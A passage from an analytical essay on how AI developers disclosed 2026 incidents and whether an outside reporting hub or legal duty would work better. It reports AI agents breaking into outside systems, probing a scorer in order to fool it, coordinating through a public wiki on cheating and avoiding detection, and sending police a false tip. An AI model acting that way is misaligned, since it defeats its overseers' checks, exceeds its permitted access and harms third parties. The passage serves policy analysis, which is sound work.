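One voluntary channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Members share with one another, not with the public, and joining is voluntary. This could solve part of Tomas's problem, since a company that received his report could warn its competitors. But he couldn't tell whether it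 had, and a developer outside the Forum would have no right to receive the warning.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed on September 29, 2026, mainly concerns checks inside each company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent members of its own board receive reports from the other three layers.

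Neither Mascellino nor Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, mentions a promise to tell competitors, governments or the public about incidents. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They may well discuss incidents there, but they could keep that promise without doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which would be difficult unless they knew about each other's failures.

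Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration that covers incident sharing, on November 9, 2026. The full text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". But on serious cyber incidents and AI control incidents, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information among companies and governments, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They name no recipient, deadline or minimum content for a report. The wording on whistleblowers is firmer, as governments "commit to offer" them confidential channels.

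CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). This seems fair on incident sharing, since a signatory that disclosed nothing next year would not clearly have broken its word. Still, the declaration at least names control incidents as something companies and governments should tell each other about.

Its membership is also incomplete. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on the day of signing and invited others to join. By the next day, the Dutch version listed nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. It no longer listed Japan's Sakana AI. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which had signed the White House accord. Microsoft and the French developer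 Mistral signed only the Paris Call, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both. Neither pledge would cover both Google and Mistral if the same flaw turned up in their models.

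## What did AI companies disclose in 2026 when the choice was largely theirs?

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call clearly requires companies to report incidents, so companies' past disclosures are the best guide to what they will disclose. Between April and August 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems, used a public website as a message board, applied for US visas and sent police a false tip about a homicide. Developers were training or testing the models at the time, so they held most of the evidence.

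Companies were also fairly free to decide whom to tell. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires them to report such events. EU law may have required them to report some of these events to a regulator, but not to the public.

The table covers seven incidents. The last two columns show how many days passed before the public learned that the developer's AI was involved. Medicare dates are in Australian time.

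| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Those affected told | Authority told | Public told, and by whom | Days from event to public | Days from developer knowing to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | FBI, by Hugging Face, before July 20; EU AI Office, date unclear | July 21, by OpenAI (Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16) | 10 | 1 |
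| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From May 24 | "Weeks" before September 4 | No notice known | European Commission, by September 7 | September 4, by outside researchers and Reuters | 103 | Weeks |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 15, by the agency affected | September 24, by the prime minister | 97 | 43 or more |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Late July | Yes, date unclear | Unclear | September 18, by *The Wall Street Journal* | 110–140 | About 50–60 |
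| Anthropic's Claude at three organisations | From April | July 23–30 | Unclear | Unclear | July 30, by Anthropic | 91–120 | 7 or fewer |
| 20 visa applications by Claude | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By December 5, apparently by Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | After September 18 | By October 9 | The police were those affected | October 9, by the police | 83 | Under 21 |

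### A quick announcement after missed warnings

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's agents were responsible, having broken in during a test of their hacking abilities, but OpenAI did not know that yet. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and on July 20 staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the day after.

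That is fast, though OpenAI could hardly have expected its part to stay hidden for long. Hugging Face had already gone public and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

OpenAI had been slower to act on what it saw inside its own network. Its technical report, published on August 26, describes several earlier warnings. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after a second alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline,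 made some changes and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The agents first got into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

The agents had taken over the server through a vulnerability in software made by JFrog, and OpenAI reported it to JFrog on July 6, a day after finding the damage. This is the routine Ines followed with Halden, and OpenAI's security staff evidently knew it well, but they had no equivalent for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI writes that the significance of the messages between agents was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response.

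Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used the technical report to criticize OpenAI for missing or failing to act on several signs. OpenAI deserves some credit for supplying the evidence. A company concerned only with its reputation could have described the break-in without mentioning the alert, which its own staff had judged not serious enough to stop the test.

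### What METR could examine

OpenAI also gave three outside researchers access, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside analysis was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

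METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its access to OpenAI. The researchers initially had two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August to clear up questions about the data and provide a more complete set, for six days in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another.

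OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts that METR reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Several matters were out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- how OpenAI conducted its investigation
- what OpenAI planned to change afterwards

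METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside METR's scope. The public therefore relies on OpenAI for the account of the missed alerts. OpenAI says that advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis.

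METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It says these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also said METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. That comparison seems too harsh, since OpenAI supplied more evidence when METR found gaps. Wildeford's broader objection, that OpenAI had set the terms of an investigation into itself, is harder to answer.

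Even so, the outside analysis changed the explanation of the attack. The Decoder had reported that its purpose was to steal the answers to the agents' test. METR found that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. A developer that accepted the first explanation might just hide its answers better, which would do little to stop agents from fooling the scorer. METR also estimated that about 700 agents took part. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned this without the transcripts.

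### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

While METR's researchers were reading transcripts, OpenAI apparently knew about another group of agents. During what seems to have been a web research test, these agents had turned DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, into a message board. According to tbreak's summary of the researchers' findings, they first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and succeeded on May 24. They then made more than 15,000 edits, many about how to cheat on their tasks or avoid detection. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June.

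Four people with no access to OpenAI found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, identifies the four as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

They shared their report with Reuters before publishing it on September 4. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that, according to two people familiar with the matter, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face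 and so would not have belonged in that report.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5 (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). According to Nolan, the company did not say when it had learned of the activity. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour and promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks.

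This defence has some merit. Anyone can edit DseWiki, and while one outside security researcher considered the agents' efforts to tamper with the site a hacking attempt, OpenAI disagreed. Companies have established practices for reporting break-ins, but not for reporting agents that post where they shouldn't. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the Hugging Face attack primarily as a security issue, and only later as a sign of models pursuing their tasks in unacceptable ways.

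But there is no sign that OpenAI wrote to the site's moderator, which it could have done without an industry standard. It did not tell Congress either. Pat Ryan, a Democratic congressman, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on September 7 but would not say when it received the report. If the report came before the Reuters story, a regulator knew about the incident while the public did not. That would be normal during an embargo, but it is hard to justify when nothing is left to fix.

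### A month before telling Australia

On June 19, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

Documents released in the Australian parliament show what happened next. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past runs. On September 10, at 2.42 in the morning, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. That was at least 29 days after OpenAI knew and 83 days after the breach. (The figure of 84 days in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*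 (2026) comes from combining an American date for the breach with an Australian date for the email.)

OpenAI later apologised. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had waited until it could send the agencies a full account, and that it conceded it should have told them earlier what it already knew. The email was only five paragraphs long, though it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A shorter version in August would have been more useful, because the portal still had the vulnerability that the agent had used, as Services Australia's staff confirmed on September 15. OpenAI did not always wait for a complete investigation, since it had told JFrog about a vulnerability within a day.

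The government lost time as well. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, on a Friday afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI could have avoided some of this delay by contacting senior officials directly, but Services Australia had advertised that address for this kind of message.

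Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). OpenAI was at fault for keeping Services Australia waiting, but it isn't in itself a mark against the company that the government made the announcement. The agency needed time to repair the portal first, and the released documents show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

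The case also partly supports voluntary disclosure. Services Australia had apparently not noticed the break-in. If OpenAI had not searched its old records and sent the email, the agency might never have known.

When OpenAI published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, it had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. It did not tell Australia for another two weeks. OpenAI's thorough disclosure of one incident therefore did not mean it had disclosed the others.

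### The same mistake at four developers

The Google and Anthropic cases allow a fairer comparison of companies because they share a cause. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several developers, had accidentally left some of its test environments connected to the internet. Models that were supposed to attack fictional companies attacked real ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents linked to Irregular, which says it notified every affected developer in late July.

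Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic encouraged other developers to do similar reviews. Meta disclosed a case of its own in August.

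On September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* had the story, Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). By then, Google had known about the break-ins for about seven or eight weeks.

Google had done part of what coordinated disclosure requires. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. She also said that Gemini stopped in each case once it had identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Publication would arguably have protected nobody else, since the public had no patch to install.

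Publication does more than warn the victims, which weakens that argument. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI had published one of its own, and another developer might have learned something from Google's. Google also did not need secrecy while it waited for a repair. Irregular told reporters on September 18 that it had resolved all the known problems on its side "weeks ago". Google gave no public reason for the remaining delay, and its rivals had disclosed this kind of incident within days or weeks.

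The comparison is imperfect because the incidents may have differed in severity, and because Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken most of the embarrassment by the time Google had to decide. The second difference, if anything, should have made it easier for Google to disclose.

### Anthropic's self-reports

Anthropic's July 30 announcement did not satisfy its critics. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, noted that the earliest of the three incidents had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had published faster than the other companies but still chose what to share, and the office complained that it was unwilling to give members of Congress information they had asked for.

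Anthropic did later publish an unflattering finding about one of the incidents. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, which could have excused its actions. To test this, Anthropic changed the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned, though narrow in scope, and released the original transcript so that others could check its analysis. An outside body would have needed access to both the transcript and the model to run the same test.

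Two other incidents came from tests on real websites. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude submitted 20 temporary visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them when the problem came to light.

On July 18, another Claude model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Nobody had asked for a false tip, but those instructions were likely to produce something like it eventually, so the fault lay at least partly with the people who designed the test.

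The police announced the incident on October 9 and noted that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip more than two months after the model sent it, so the company had known about it for less than three weeks before the announcement. The police probably could not have traced the tip to an AI model on their own, which suggests that Anthropic told them.

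Perhaps the best example of candour in 2026 concerns a flaw, not an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic discovered it had left the filters off on platforms where contractors chat with its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk. It still corrected its February risk report, raising its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and wrote that other such problems were now more likely to exist. Few outsiders could have discovered the gap, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it.

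### How many incidents stayed private?

In three of the seven cases in the table, the developer was apparently the first to tell the public that its AI was responsible. Someone else was first in the other four. The table can't show what share of their incidents companies disclose, because it includes only incidents that somebody revealed, and nobody outside the companies knows how many others there were. If another 13 remain secret, developers were the first to disclose 3 of 20 incidents, or 15%, rather than 43%.

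Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. In principle, one could estimate the number of AI incidents in a similar way, by checking what share of the incidents that outsiders discover are ones companies had already disclosed. But journalists have little reason to report that they have rediscovered a published incident, so the news contains mostly incidents that companies had kept quiet.

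Some evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. Five days after the wiki story, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported further findings by outside researchers. The researchers could find these traces because the agents had left them on public pages. If an agent misbehaves on a private server, outsiders learn of it only if the server's owner notices and discloses it. The known cases therefore probably over-represent agents that acted in public and victims with good security teams, like Hugging Face's.

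The four cases that others revealed show that developers sometimes know about an incident for weeks without telling the public, but they don't show a common motive. OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating the Medicare breach, Google had told the affected companies, and Anthropic may have been waiting for the police to speak first. Only the wiki case includes testimony that officials kept an incident quiet while they dealt with the fallout from another, and that testimony comes from people Reuters did not name.

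Much of the delay came before anyone at the developer knew about the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. Anthropic took at least two months to find the false tip and about three months to find the first of its break-ins. Publication helped, since OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same attack. But a deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident can only shorten the delay between discovery and reporting. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on August 12, the agency would still have heard about the break-in almost eight weeks late.

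## Why might an outside body do better than the companies themselves?

A developer that finds an incident in its old records, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026, has to decide whether to tell anyone. Even a company that cares about safety can have a reason to keep quiet. Reporting takes staff time and can bring bad headlines, lawsuits and questions from regulators, while much of the benefit goes to other developers, who can look for the same problem in their own systems.

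That is the main argument for an outside body. People also argue that companies judge their own cases, seldom warn their rivals and can always give themselves more time. Some of these arguments support a central hub that shares reports, some support a legal duty to report, and a few support something else.

### When keeping quiet pays

Suppose that ten companies build AI agents, and one of them discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used kind of test environment. Reporting this would cost the company $5 million in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. It would gain $2 million, perhaps because another developer would suggest a better fix. Each of the nine other developers would gain $3 million from the warning.

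If the company reported, it would lose 3 and the others would gain 27 between them, for a net gain of 24. But the company decides alone, so it does not report.

These numbers are invented and leave out the benefit to the public, but the costs they represent are real. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that companies worried about liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury what their investigations find to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Disclosure can also lower share prices. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, cite research in which companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach.

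Suppose that each of the ten companies finds one such flaw. If all ten report, each loses 3 on its own report and gains 27 from the other nine, so each ends up 24 better off. A company that kept quiet while the others reported would do better still, gaining the full 27. If every company reasons this way, none will report, and each will gain 0 instead of 24.

A voluntary club such as the Frontier Model Forum could solve this by expelling members that don't contribute, since no member would want to give up 27 to save 3. This is a serious argument for self-governance, but members cannot easily tell a company that is hiding a flaw from one that has nothing to report.

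Competition adds to the problem. In one model that Laube and Böhme review, companies willingly share security information when their information assets complement each other, but not when they can substitute for each other. Rival AI developers sell similar products, so a warning may help a competitor win customers. They do share an interest in preventing some problems, such as theft of their models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, concludes that reporting systems work best for risks that everyone involved wants to address. But a company has much less to gain from telling its rivals that its own agents have been breaking into websites.

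### What would change the decision

If a company saves 3 by keeping quiet about a flaw, it would be better off reporting if either the expected penalty for silence or the reward for reporting were more than 3. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If a regulator would discover one hidden flaw in ten, the fine would have to exceed 30. If it would discover only one in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed 300.

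Laube and Böhme model a law that requires companies to report security breaches to an authority, which enforces it through random audits. A company that an audit catches pays a sanction and also bears the cost of disclosure that it had tried to avoid. It therefore reports only if the chance of an audit is at least

cost of disclosure ÷ (cost of disclosure + sanction).

With a net cost of 3, the chance of an audit would have to be at least 10% if the sanction were 27, and at least 20% if it were 12. The formula assumes that an audit always finds the breach. Real audits would miss some breaches, because an auditor at an AI developer might have to search billions of agent runs, as OpenAI did before it found the Medicare breach. The sanction would therefore have to be larger.

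An audit also cannot show whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it, so in the model both kinds of company pay the sanction. This penalizes the honest company but gives every company a reason to look for breaches. Laube and Böhme conclude that, even under optimistic assumptions, it may be difficult to set a sanction that makes the law do more good than harm. The law is most likely to help when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure costs companies little, companies detect most of their breaches, and the authority is good at turning reports into useful advice.

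AI developers meet these conditions only in part. The same attack often works on several companies' models, but in 2026 developers took months to notice some of their own incidents. The quality of the advice would depend on the authority. A duty to report to an office that does nothing with the reports would have the cost of 5 without the gain of 27. The case for a duty therefore depends partly on having a competent hub.

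In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme found that compulsory sharing may lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. This may be less of a worry in AI for now, given how long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed.

Some evidence suggests that penalties change companies' behaviour. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) used records of data breaches from 2005 to 2016 and found that policies that made a breach more expensive reduced a company's later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the policy. But the records include only breaches that came to light, so part of the reduction could be due to companies hiding breaches better.

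A hub could also persuade the company to report without any penalty. If it accepted reports in confidence and in one standard form, the cost of reporting might fall from 5 to below 2, and the company would gain by reporting. Alternatively, the hub could make reporting more valuable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that a government-run database should accept anonymised reports and, in return, give the industry benefits such as trend analysis and bulletins on good practice. The bulletins would reward reporting only if companies that didn't report couldn't get them. A public body would find it awkward to withhold them, because those companies' customers need protection too.

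Rewarding accurate reports is harder. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that pool reports and earn credit when their reports prove accurate. They report truthfully if the credit is worth more than the added costs of compliance and leaks. The model assumes that the truth is equally likely to come out whatever an institution reports. That assumption often fails for AI incidents such as the Medicare breach, which might never have come out if OpenAI had kept quiet.

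If a report of an unfixed flaw leaks, it can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. Sharing the report is worth 24 to the developers as a group, so silence is better if the expected damage from a leak is more than 24. A leak that would do 240 of damage passes that threshold if its probability is above 10%, and one that would do 2,400 passes it if its probability is above 1%.

A fine large enough to make companies report flaws would also make them send working attacks to a central office that can't protect them. A law should therefore require companies to send working attacks only if the office can keep them secure. Often, a company could tell the others what to check without revealing the method. Bommasani and colleagues likewise think general information about a risk can be public, and would reserve coordinated disclosure for the details of specific vulnerabilities.

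### One warning for ten developers

Even a company or researcher who wants to report a flaw may not reach everyone affected. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems tell nobody, or tell only one developer when others have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues point out that the developer who is told has a competitive reason not to tell the others.

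Connecting each of 20 finders directly to each of 10 developers requires 200 links. Connecting them through a central hub requires 30, one for each finder and one for each developer. With only one finder and two developers, though, a hub would increase the links from two to three.

The count also overstates the benefit, because few finders need to reach all ten developers, and a website such as FLARE-AI could send out copies of a report without keeping any. But if five finders reported the same flaw, a hub with staff could send each developer one report instead of five. It could also work out who else needs to know.

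Longpre and Appel propose a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to suppliers of training data, developers, sites that host models, makers of apps and government agencies, and eventually to the public. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of why so many groups need the reports. If an image model readily produces synthetic images of child abuse, the suppliers of its training data should check whether they have real ones, and companies that have built apps on the model should check what their apps can produce.

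A hub could also notice patterns that no single company can see. Suppose that ten companies' chatbots each normally draw two complaints a month about dangerous advice on combining medicines, like the advice Tomas found, and that one month each draws four. Chance alone would give a company four or more complaints about one month in seven, so none of the ten has much reason to investigate. A hub that received all the complaints would count 40 instead of the usual 20, and a total that high would occur by chance about once in 19,000 months.

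Real evidence is even more scattered than this. Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident may be spread among cloud providers, partner companies and the makers of apps that use a model's answers. Pooling the evidence helps only if these organisations count roughly the same things. Even then, a burst of press coverage could raise complaints everywhere without any change in the chatbots.

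But pooling does not require every company to take part. If three of the ten developers stayed out, the other seven would still have 28 complaints in a month instead of the usual 14, an increase that chance would produce about once in 1,600 months. Routing and pooling are therefore much stronger arguments for a hub than for a legal duty. A duty becomes important if the companies with the worst problems stay out, which is quite possible when membership is voluntary.

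### Who judges, and who can extend the deadline

A company that handles its own reports decides whether its product has a flaw, how serious the flaw is and whether anyone else should know. It may decide badly without being dishonest. When a security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's agents in June 2026, on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. People who have a schedule to keep and don't want to disappoint their colleagues tend to prefer the reassuring explanation.

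An outside judge would not have the same reasons to be reassured. However, neither a hub nor a duty to report would be enough to provide one. A company could meet its duty by sending a short, misleading account, and a hub could pass it on unchanged. The judge needs access to the evidence, which METR had only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Bommasani and colleagues propose a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers should use what developers know about their own systems while making sure that someone independent can check what they say. Such checking requires a power to inspect, or at least a contract that the company cannot change partway through.

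A company that sets its own disclosure deadline can also always extend it, as OpenAI did in effect when it waited to give Australia a full account. Under Longpre and Appel's proposal, the Center would decide how long to wait before publishing sensitive flaws. A developer that wanted more time would have to give its reasons to the Center, which could refuse.

The best-known evidence that such pressure works comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to estimate how disclosure affects patching. Vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the vulnerability was public. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the vulnerability was secret, disclosure would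 raise this to about 5%, and the average wait would fall from 50 days to 20.

Vendors also responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC disclosed than to others. This suggests that a respected coordinator gets more attention than a lone finder, although CERT/CC may simply have handled more important cases.

This evidence is observational. People chose which vulnerabilities to publish and when, so it is hard to isolate the effect of publication. For example, a blog's reanalysis of the data, Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), found that before any adjustment, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blog's explanation is that finders tend to report the most dangerous vulnerabilities privately, and vendors fix those first.

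The blog concludes that, after allowing for severity and other factors, patches took 35% longer when disclosure was private, or 63% longer in a revised model. Both models fit the data poorly, and the blog also seems to misread them. They estimate the rate at which patches appear, so a positive figure for private disclosure would normally mean faster patching. The blog's results give severe vulnerabilities a positive figure, and it says vendors fix those sooner. Unless the blog coded private disclosure the other way round, its reanalysis is evidence against Arora and colleagues, so it is safer not to count it as support.

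Arora and colleagues' result is still a reason to think that publication speeds up repairs. It is weaker evidence about who should publish, because a finder acting alone can also threaten to go public. It also doesn't show that AI developers would respond as software vendors did more than 20 years ago, when a vendor could usually fix a vulnerability by correcting some code. Getting a patch sooner may not be worth it if attackers get the details first, so the best deadline is a separate question.

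### The case for leaving it to the companies

Companies know far more about their systems than any outside body could, and they can act on that knowledge immediately. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Microsoft does this. It draws on hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and examines a smaller set of serious ones in depth.

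The same symptom often had several possible causes. A chatbot's nonsense answers, for instance, could come from a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a coding mistake or a customer misusing the service. An outsider who saw only the answers could not tell which. Microsoft's engineers could look at the logs, and they often restored the service before anyone had fixed the underlying cause. They resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents by going back to an earlier version or setting, and 7.6% by changing code. A rule that made them wait for an outside body's approval would have prolonged many of these problems.

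No outside body could read hundreds of thousands of reports from one company, so someone inside has to sort them first. Even the company's own automatic alerts were false alarms 11.0% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA's work on mandatory cyber incident reports would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed this.

These are good reasons for companies to keep control of diagnosis and repair, but weaker reasons to let them decide whether anyone else hears about a serious incident, because an engineer can restore a service and a colleague can report the incident later that day.

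Sidhu and colleagues cite the same study for their figure that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. For Microsoft's other cloud services, the share was only 13.7%. Monitoring plainly missed a lot. But "people" includes both Microsoft's own engineers and its customers, and Chen and colleagues do not say how many reports came from each. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the figure may fall as monitoring improves.

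Most of the serious incidents (85.5%) were also ordinary service failures, in which a service was slow, unavailable or impossible to set up. The other 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. Users often found the bad output, probably because a monitor can measure response times more easily than it can detect poor advice.

The 38.3% figure therefore supports giving people an easy way to report problems, which a company can do itself, as Microsoft evidently did. It does not show that a central hub would find more problems, much less that the law should require customers to report them. Engineers resolved incidents faster when monitors raised the alarm than when people did, and 90.7% of the monitors' alerts went to the right team the first time, compared with about 86% of reports from people. Bommasani and colleagues suggest compulsory reporting for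 developers and voluntary reporting for users, which fits this evidence better than a single rule for both.

Companies can also change their rules more quickly than a legislature. The judges at DEF CON changed their prizes within a day when participants began mass-producing jailbreaks. An official form written in 2024 might have had no box for agents that leave each other messages on a wiki. But a company can narrow its rules just as quickly, and may be most tempted to do so just after an embarrassing report. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a compulsory system start with a few clearly defined harms, review them regularly and let the responsible agency add others. An outside body with that authority would change its rules more slowly than a company but much faster than a legislature.

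Finally, companies have reputations to protect. The 2.1% fall in market value after a breach gives them a strong reason to prevent breaches, even without a regulator's penalty, but it also gives them a reason to hide them. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes an incident loses market value, while a company that keeps quiet about the same kind of incident avoids the loss.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency rules with independent checks could create a "race to the top", because customers could see which companies take more care. That would require all competitors to publish comparable information, so the argument from reputation supports a legal duty to disclose. A duty would not bring in every report. They note that compliance is low even where reporting bad reactions to vaccines is compulsory. But a duty would make a company that disclosed an incident less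 likely to be the only one.

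## What should have to be reported?

The effect of a reporting requirement depends on which events trigger it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California has since joined them, and New York and Illinois will follow on January 1, 2027. Yet Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states' definition of a reportable incident, even though agents have broken into several companies and a national health insurance portal.

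### The official definitions

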